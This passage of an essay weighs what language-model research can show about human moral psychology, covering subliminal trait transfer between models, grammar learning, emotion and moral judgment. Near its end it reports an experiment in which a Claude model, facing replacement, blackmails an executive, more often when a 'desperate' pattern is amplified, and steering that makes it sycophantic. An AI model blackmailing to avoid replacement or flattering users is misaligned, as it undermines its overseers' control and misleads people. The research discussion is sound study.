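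The facts could identify Hitler together even if none of them did so alone. If each fact is true of one person in five and the facts are unrelated, fifteen of them together would be true of only one person in about 30 billion, which is far more people than are alive. A network trained on a lot of historical text can therefore identify the person the answers describe, even if someone checking the examples one at a time would see nothing wrong.

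Evans's explanation of such results is similar to the persona selection model. Pretraining text contains hardly any characters who are Victorian about birds and modern about everything else, so a thoroughly Victorian assistant is more probable. He admits that nobody has a full explanation, since neural networks can also learn very specific habits.

A birdwatcher who learns old bird names from an antique guidebook does not start to think that the telegraph is new. She knows where the names came from, and learning them gives her no reason to revise her other beliefs, which came from school, newspapers and her own experience of modern life.

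The human parallel is with how we judge other people. If we found an unsigned letter full of old bird names, we would guess that its author lived in the nineteenth century and would not expect it to mention television. A historian who read the 90 answers might well recognise Hitler. A person would draw such conclusions only about someone else, but fine-tuning can make a model behave as if they were true of itself. The insecure-code result may have arisen in the same way. If so, it resembles a reader's judgement that a programmer is malicious more than a change in the programmer's own character.

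A defender of the comparison could reply that Bem's theory removes this distinction, because he thought we learn about ourselves the same way we learn about others. But Bem thought people do this mainly when their inner feelings are weak or unclear. People already know what century they live in, so they don't need to infer it from their vocabulary.

### A liking for cats in a list of numbers

Weird generalization depends on what the training examples mean, but in subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, the examples seem to mean nothing. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers tell one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of numbers. They remove anything that refers to the trait, then fine-tune another copy, the student, on 10,000 of the lists. When they ask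 the student 50 questions about its preferences, such as its favourite animal, it names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning. Misaligned behaviour can pass between models in a similar way.

Evans compares the numbers to a fingerprint. Giving the teacher a new preference slightly changes which numbers it produces. The student has almost the same network, so training it to produce those numbers partly recreates the preference. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that this requires the teacher and student to start from the same initial values, because otherwise training on the numbers would not recreate the same preference.

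In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested that claim on Pythia, a family of small models whose makers released several versions with different starting values and orders of training data. The table shows how often a student came to favour the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did, and how much its probability of naming that animal typically rose in those cases.

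| Teacher and student | How often it happened | Typical rise |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting values, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting values, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting values and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared starting point is therefore not necessary, but it made a very large difference in this experiment. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities for each next token instead of on lists of numbers, students that started from the same model as the teacher had no consistent advantage. That method gives the student much more information, including the probability the teacher assigns to the animal's name.

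The student's new preference can be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using an opening line that identified the student as ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers when tested with the same line, but in only 0.9 per cent when the line identified it as Qwen. They found no effect when they trained the whole network instead of a small set of added weights, though Tang and colleagues did find one in Pythia.

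It is also unclear what the student acquires. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that studies with teachers that love an animal cannot show whether the student gains the preference or only a tendency to mention the animal. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students also acquire traits related to the teacher's, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's own trait. For example, a teacher that loves emerald might produce a student that prefers a different shade of green.

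People do influence each other without noticing. A child may learn to fear dogs from the way a parent's grip tightens on her hand, but almost anyone could pick up on that sign of fear, whether or not their brain resembles the parent's. To acquire a trait as these students do, a person would have to become fond of cats by memorising numbers an identical twin had chosen, and habituation, affection and self-perception don't work like that.

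### Does a different origin mean a different mechanism?

Concluding from results like these that models cannot have character risks what Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf call anthropocentric bias. One form of this bias is to conclude that a model lacks an ability when something incidental kept it from showing that ability. Andrew Lampinen found an example in research on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. Models had seemed worse than people at handling these sentences, but only the people had received training for the task. After a short prompt with a few examples, large models did better than the people.

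The other form is to deny that a model has an ability because it uses a different method. When Anthropic's researchers looked inside a Claude model as it added 36 and 59, they found one pathway estimating the rough size of the answer and another working out the last digit. Schools do not teach addition this way, but the model can still add. Similarly, if a model told the truth across many situations, including those where a lie would have earned it a better score, we should not deny that it is honest just because it had no childhood.

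Long makes a similar point about animals. He says researchers both overestimated and underestimated them when the main question was whether animals acted like humans. He also thinks a model's particular errors can show how it differs from us, provided someone explains what the errors imply.

This warning guards against unfair comparisons between models and people, but it does not help anyone who wants to use models to learn about people. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model can be competent without working as we do. If they are right, studying an honest model might teach us nothing about what makes a person honest.

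A different origin does not prove that the mechanism is different, either. Octopus and human eyes evolved separately, yet both use a lens to focus an image on a retina. Similarly, a woman who learned honesty from strict parents and a man who learned it after a friend cheated him may now tell the truth for the same reasons. But a different origin does remove one reason to expect a shared mechanism, so the evidence for one has to come from somewhere else.

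Inoculation is the most promising place to look, because the self-perception account predicts that learning more about a past action can change what we conclude from it, while the account based on surprise makes no such prediction. A programmer who finds out that the flawed code she wrote for a stranger was for a security class has less reason to think badly of herself. Researchers could test whether something similar happens in models by fine-tuning one on insecure code and then training it on documents explaining that the code was for such a class.

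Researchers would need a comparison group trained on equally long documents about an unrelated subject, since Tagade and colleagues found that even training on general knowledge questions removed most of GPT-4.1's misalignment. If surprise during the original training is all that matters, the explanation should reduce misalignment no more than the unrelated documents do, because it comes too late to make the code less surprising. If it reduced misalignment much more, that would suggest that the malice depends partly on how the network represents the reason for the act, as a person's guilt often depends partly on how they see their own reason.

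## What have models shown about people so far?

We can learn about people from a language model even if it acquires its abilities in a way no person does. The existence proofs described earlier are arguments from sufficiency. If a network trained only on text can do something, then text is enough to teach that ability to at least some learner. These arguments don't require experiments on people because they only establish what is possible. Claims about how people actually think or behave do require such experiments, and very few findings from language models have been tested that way.

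### Learning grammar from text

Linguists have argued about sufficiency for longer than moral psychologists have. To turn "The man who did read the book will leave" into a question, an English speaker moves "will" to the front, not "did", although "did" comes first. Sentences that would show a child which word to move make up less than 0.1 per cent of what adults say to children, by one estimate, yet children usually get it right by about the age of five. Noam Chomsky concluded from cases like this that children must be born with some knowledge of grammar. Butterfill, in a course on moral psychology, sets out the reasoning in steps that come from Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz. Slightly shortened, they are:

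1. Children acquire the rule.
2. To learn it from data, they would need certain crucial evidence.
3. They don't get that evidence.
4. So they don't learn the rule from data.
5. Whatever children don't learn from data, they acquire with innate help.
6. So they acquire the rule with innate help.

A language model can be a counterexample to premise 2. If it starts with no grammar and learns the rule without the supposedly crucial evidence, then that evidence isn't necessary for learning the rule. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls this an "empiricist existence proof". Trott's *In cautious defense of LLM-ology* (2023) similarly recommends using models as a baseline for how much anyone could learn from language alone. Trott and his colleagues found that GPT-3 could partly track what other people know, but not as well as human participants. People may therefore learn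 some of this ability from language. The ability matters for morality because we blame people less for harm they could not have foreseen.

The counterexample works only if the model has no other advantage over children, but most models train on far more language than a child hears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models* cites an estimate that children hear between two and seven million words a year, while recent models train on tens of trillions of tokens. Even at seven million words a year, a child would need more than a million years to hear ten trillion words. *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) concludes that models learn language because their input is rich, whereas people learn it despite poor input.

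Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, made the comparison fairer by training small models on 10 to 50 million words, mostly transcribed speech. That is roughly as much as children have heard by ages three to five. With only 10 million words, the models did better than chance on the kinds of rule that Chomsky's followers consider hardest to learn. But as the amount of text grew, they learned less efficiently than children do. Building in some biases towards grammatical structure improved the models' grammar overall but didn't consistently help with these rules. So innate grammar is not the only way to learn such rules, but we still don't know how children learn them so quickly.

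### Do children hear enough to learn right from wrong?

John Mikhail applies Chomsky's argument to morality. *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus* replies to Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist who had criticised the idea of innate moral knowledge. Mikhail says Sripada pictures children as learning simple commands, such as "share your toys". Mikhail thinks even young children know something more like a legal code, with abstract theories of crime, contract and agency. For example, children of three or four can treat a deliberate push as worse than an accidental one, though few parents explain what an intention is. Mikhail concludes that we are born with a moral grammar, which breaks an act down into its causes, intentions and effects before we judge it.

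Shaun Nichols argues in *Rational Rules* (2021) that children could learn such distinctions by ordinary statistical reasoning. Suppose that a girl hears adults complain about five wrongs, and all five are things that someone did, such as hitting or grabbing. She considers two possible rules. One forbids causing harm, and the other forbids both causing harm and allowing it. If the broader rule were in force, we might expect half of the complaints to be about allowing harm. The probability that all five would be about causing it is then

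(1/2)⁵ = 1/32,

compared with 1 under the narrower rule. If she thought the two rules equally likely at first, she should now be about 97 per cent confident in the narrower one. She has learned to distinguish doing harm from allowing it, although nobody ever mentioned the distinction.

If a model learned Mikhail's distinctions from no more than a child hears, that would refute the claim that nobody could learn them from so little. Children might still be born with a moral grammar, even if they could have learned the distinctions without one.

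Today's large models cannot even refute the claim about what is learnable. The kind of text they were trained on is a bigger problem than the amount. It includes criminal codes, court judgments and philosophers' essays on the very distinctions that Mikhail thinks children can't pick up from experience. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites research that found moral categories in networks' internal activity, and suggests that statistical learning can produce moral abstractions "without explicit moral supervision". Nobody labelled the pretraining text as moral or immoral, but a network trained on sermons, advice columns and parenting manuals has been given a great deal of explicit moral teaching.

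Fu (2023), in *Do we have a unified moral faculty?*, draws the stronger conclusion that people have no psychological mechanism devoted to morality, and treats the performance of language models as further evidence. But showing that general learning is enough for a task doesn't show that people lack a dedicated mechanism for it. Networks can learn to recognise faces by general methods that work equally well for cars, yet people have a brain region that responds mainly to faces. Fu's conclusion therefore has to rest on her other arguments, which don't depend on machines.

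A better test would copy the design that Yang and colleagues used for grammar. Researchers would train a model on about as much speech as a child hears, after removing remarks such as "he didn't mean to" that connect blame with intention. They would then check whether the model still treated deliberate harm as worse than accidental harm. They should not turn the model into an assistant before testing it, because that training can add moral preferences, such as the chatbots' exaggerated preference for doing nothing.

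This test would in one respect be easier to interpret than the one for grammar. Engineers designed the networks behind language models to process language, so the design may favour certain grammars, but nobody designed the networks to favour a morality. However, a failure would prove little, because children learn from more than words. They see a brother cry after they push him and hear the anger in a parent's voice.

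Linguists also ask whether models can learn languages that no child could. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Julie Kallini and colleagues found that models learn languages with familiar human rules more easily than artificial ones, such as a language in which every sentence is reversed. Moral psychologists could similarly train models on stories from an invented society that always punishes accidents more severely than deliberate harm. If Mikhail is right, children should find this moral code very hard to learn. If models learned it as easily as ours, that would suggest they don't learn morality as children do, even if their verdicts closely match people's.

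### Does moral judgment need emotion?

Many philosophers since David Hume have thought that moral judgment depends on feeling. Jesse Prinz holds that judging an act to be wrong partly consists in having an emotion towards it. In *Sentimental Rules* (2004), Nichols argued more moderately that moral judgment normally depends on both a rule against the act and an emotional response to it. A language model that makes good moral judgments looks like a counterexample, since it has no body and probably no feelings.

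Psychologists have had a similar debate about psychopaths, who seem to feel little guilt or sympathy. In 1995, James Blair reported that psychopathic offenders failed to distinguish moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. But in 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues told offenders in advance how many of the acts on a list were of each kind, and those with high psychopathy scores sorted them about as well as the rest. These offenders may have known only what other people consider wrong, without judging the acts wrong themselves, and the same could be true of a model that sorts the acts correctly.

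If a model without emotions can sort acts into right and wrong roughly as people do, then emotions are not necessary for that task. This would not refute Prinz's view that a moral judgment partly consists in an emotion. On that view, the model is only predicting moral judgments, however accurate its verdicts are.

The success also leaves open whether people could have developed morality without emotion. A woman who has been blind from birth can learn from books that ripe tomatoes are red, but only because other people have seen colours and written about them. Similarly, a model learns from text by people who felt anger and guilt. Children also hear far less language than a model is trained on, so they may need emotion to learn morality even if a model doesn't.

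A language model may also have some of what sentimentalists consider important. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had it write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and recorded the internal activity typical of each emotion. They then ranked 64 activities by having the model choose between pairs of them. "Help someone defraud elderly people of their savings" ranked far below formatting data into tables.

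When Sofroniew and colleagues artificially strengthened the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity, the activity's rating rose by 212 points on average. Strengthening the "hostile" pattern lowered it by 303. On the usual scale for such ratings, the model would choose an activity it had previously chosen half the time about 77 per cent of the time with the first pattern and 15 per cent with the second. The researchers call these patterns part of the model's "functional emotions", and stress that they don't imply that the model feels anything.

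So we can't assume that the model made its moral judgments without emotion of any kind. Researchers could suppress the emotion patterns and check whether the model still distinguished cruelty from bad table manners. If it did, that would be much better evidence that a system can make the distinction without emotion. If it didn't, sentimentalists would have an interesting result about one model but would still need evidence that people depend on emotion in the same way.

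### Sentences that excite or quiet the brain

The clearest success in applying a language model result to people concerns language, not morality. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) wanted to control activity in the language network, a set of brain regions that respond much more to language than to anything else. They scanned five people's brains as they read 1,000 six-word sentences, then ran the same sentences through GPT2-XL, an early OpenAI model, and fitted a formula that predicted the brain's response from the model's internal activity.

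The researchers used the formula to search about 1.8 million other sentences. They picked 250 that should produce a very strong response, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will," and 250 that should produce a very weak one, such as "We were sitting on the couch." They then scanned three new people. Compared with ordinary sentences, the response was about 86 per cent higher for the first set and 98 per cent lower for the second. In four more people, scanned with a different procedure, the differences were 13 and 57 per cent. The response depended most on how surprising and how well formed a sentence was.

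Another version of the experiment partly failed. Instead of searching for sentences, the researchers had a program alter random ones to make the predicted response as high or as low as possible. In two people, the altered sentences raised the response by 57 per cent but did not lower it. Many were little more than lists of words, and the formula had never been fitted to text like that.

The predictions held for new sentences in new people, which is impressive with so few participants. The researchers used scans of five people to work out how GPT2-XL and the brain were related, much as engineers work out how a scale model relates to a ship, rather than assuming that an effect found in GPT2-XL would appear in the brain. Nobody has done this for character. A study of guilt could ask people how guilty they would feel in various situations, fit a formula that predicts their answers from a model's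 internal activity, and test it on other people.

Success in modeling how people process language also doesn't guarantee success in modeling the rest of the mind. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes language models as the best available models of the brain's language network, but adds that "the language network is not the whole mind". A person's honesty presumably depends on much more of the brain than the part that processes sentences.

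### Why are people's probability estimates incoherent?

Model results can also lead psychologists to reconsider their explanation of a known fact about people. The probability that tomorrow will be rainy, plus the probability that it will be cold but not rainy, must equal the probability that it will be rainy, cold, or both. When psychologists ask people for the three probabilities separately, the first two usually add up to more than the third.

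Jian-Qiao Zhu and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2020. When we estimate a probability, we imagine a few cases and count how often the event happens. Since a few cases are not much to go on, we then adjust the answer towards the middle of the scale, as Bayes' rule recommends if we had no strong expectation beforehand. If the underlying probability is *p*, the number of imagined cases is *N*, and the strength of the adjustment is *β*, the average estimate is

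(*Np* + *β*) / (*N* + 2*β*).

If *N* is 8 and *β* is 1, underlying probabilities of 0.3 for rain, 0.2 for cold without rain, and 0.5 for either produce average estimates of 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50. The first two estimates therefore add up to 0.60 instead of 0.50. The formula also predicts that the error will disappear when an equation has the same number of probabilities on each side, and people's errors nearly do disappear in that case.

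In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models similar questions about 24 pairs of events in English weather and world affairs. All four models showed the same pattern of errors as people. The larger models were more coherent, but none was perfectly coherent.

According to Harvard Magazine's *Studying ChatGPT Like a Psychologist*, Tom Griffiths concluded from this that psychologists may need a better explanation of the human errors, because models lack the prior knowledge that would lead people to make Bayesian estimates. But the paper he wrote with Zhu suggests that predicting the next word is itself an implicit form of Bayesian inference. If so, the same explanation might be right for both people and models.

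Neither version gives us new evidence about people, since psychologists had already found the errors in people. The resemblance is also easy to produce, because answering 0.5 to every question would lead to errors in the same direction, as Zhu and Griffiths point out. They also acknowledge that the models' answers don't clearly support the Bayesian explanation over an older one that attributes the errors to random noise.

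More recent work makes it harder to believe that models are good Bayesians underneath. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models failed to update their probabilities accurately on new evidence when they didn't reason in writing. Written reasoning helped all of them substantially in a version of Twenty Questions. So Griffiths had a good reason to reopen the question about people, but we can't answer it from the models' errors.

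Sripada has changed his mind about people for a similar reason. Psychologists often distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, and he had assumed that evolution hard-wired the division. According to Sutton's *What AI is teaching us about the human mind*, Sripada now doubts this because language models developed a similar division just by learning to predict text. This is an argument from sufficiency, so it shows at most that evolution did not have to build the division in. Sripada plans to compare brain scans with models' internal activity to see where the two match. The results could matter for moral psychology, since Joshua Greene uses the same division to explain many of our reactions to moral dilemmas.

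### Has a moral finding gone from a model to people?

A search found no moral effect that researchers first found in a language model and then tested on people. There may be one, but it is not well known. The confirmed hypothesis that Lelonkiewicz describes came from a model, but it was about language.

Researchers usually use what is known about people to study models, rather than the reverse. Han (2023), in *Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education*, gave ChatGPT a test of moral reasoning that 1,596 people, mostly young women, had already taken. It scored at about their 40th percentile. In one dilemma, a woman recognises an escaped prisoner, and ChatGPT's first answer was that she should report him. Han then had it draw moral lessons from Martin Luther King's *Letter from Birmingham Jail* and reconsider the dilemma in light of them, and its new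 answer was that she should not.

A psychologist could easily try this on students. Half would read King's letter, half would read something unrelated, and all would then judge the dilemma. Unlike ChatGPT, the students should not be told to apply the letter's lessons, because a change of verdict might then show only that they were following instructions.

Other studies come close. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) uses 14 studies that a large project had already repeated with human participants. One tested Joshua Knobe's finding that people are more likely to call a side effect intentional if it is harmful than if it is helpful. Wu and Dreher's study of whistleblowing also relied on existing human data. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) ran new experiments on people, but they tested how talking to a model affects people's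 morality. A language model can change someone's moral views without being a good model of that person's mind, just as a persuasive friend can.

Chatbots showed a yes-no bias that people did not share, which is the nearest thing to a failed transfer from models to people. The researchers tested chatbots and people within the same project, so they were not checking a prediction from models, but anyone who had predicted the same bias in people would have been wrong. We can't tell from one case how often moral effects in models are absent in people.

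### A leap from desperate models to flexible people

Some writers have drawn conclusions about people without such tests. Steven Hayes, the psychologist who developed Acceptance and Commitment Therapy, responds to the emotion study by Sofroniew and colleagues in *Moral Education of AI*. His therapy aims to build what he calls psychological flexibility, which includes the ability "to hold a hard feeling without collapsing into it" and to act on one's values. He writes that decades of research on people had pointed to this quality, and that the Anthropic team "just bumped into it from the other direction".

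Most of his essay argues from people to machines, and recommends training AI systems in the way that good parents raise children. But the remark about the other direction treats the study as independent support for a theory about people. Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

1. When the model's desperation increases, it is more likely to resort to blackmail, and when its warmth increases, it is more likely to flatter.
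2. So the model behaves best when its emotions are balanced.
3. This balance is psychological flexibility.
4. So the study supports the theory that flexibility helps people to behave well.

The evidence for premise 1 is strong. The blackmail test used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the test too often. In the test, the model plays an assistant that reads a company's emails and discovers that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The table shows how often the model resorted to blackmail when the researchers strengthened or weakened two of the emotion patterns by the same amount.

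| Change to the model | Blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More desperate | 72% |
| Less calm | 66% |
| Less desperate | 0% |
| More calm | 0% |

In a separate test, strengthening the "happy", "loving" or "calm" pattern made the model more sycophantic, and weakening it made the model harsher. For instance, the model normally disagreed politely with a user who believed their paintings predicted disasters, but strengthening the "loving" pattern made it describe the paintings as a gift.

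Premise 2 is a reasonable interpretation, and Sofroniew and colleagues also recommend emotional balance. But the detailed results fit the premise less neatly, since strengthening either the "happy" or the "sad" pattern reduced blackmail. Weakening the "nervous" pattern increased blackmail, and the model then expressed fewer moral doubts. This last result may fit Hayes's view best, because he thinks unpleasant feelings such as guilt can be healthy.

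Premise 3 is the step that lacks evidence. These experiments changed the strength of an emotion pattern, but flexibility is about how someone responds to a feeling, whatever its strength. A man who takes a tranquilliser before a difficult meeting may behave well, but he has not learned to cope with fear. Strengthening the model's "calm" pattern was more like giving it a tranquilliser than like Hayes's therapy, which teaches people to act well without first getting rid of the fear.

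To test for flexibility, researchers could hold the "desperate" pattern at the level that led to blackmail 72 per cent of the time, then train the model to acknowledge pressure and act on its values anyway. If blackmail became rare while the pattern stayed just as strong, the model would have something like the flexibility Hayes describes.

Even then, the conclusion about people would not follow. The study had no human participants, and the emotion patterns came from stories the model wrote. The "desperate" pattern therefore reflects what the model has learned about how desperate characters behave. Sofroniew and colleagues think the parallels with human emotion probably come from the human text it was trained on. That text probably includes a lot of popular psychology, perhaps even Hayes's own books. If so, the study is not independent evidence about flexibility, because the model learned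 about emotion from people.

The patterns also differ from human feelings, which can last for days. They mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and the same pattern represents an emotion whether it belongs to the assistant, the user or a character in a story. This matters for the theory because flexibility concerns a person's relation to their own feelings. Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs* calls it debatable whether a model's emotional computations can teach us about those in brains.

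The theory of flexibility has to be judged by research on people, so none of this counts against it. But the study suggests an experiment that could separate the effects of flexibility from those of calm. Psychologists could teach some people to accept unpleasant feelings, teach others to relax, and leave a third group untrained, then put everyone under pressure and give them a chance to cheat. If Hayes is right, the people who learned acceptance should cheat less than the untrained group even if they feel just as stressed. If calm is what matters, acceptance should reduce cheating only to the extent that it reduces stress.
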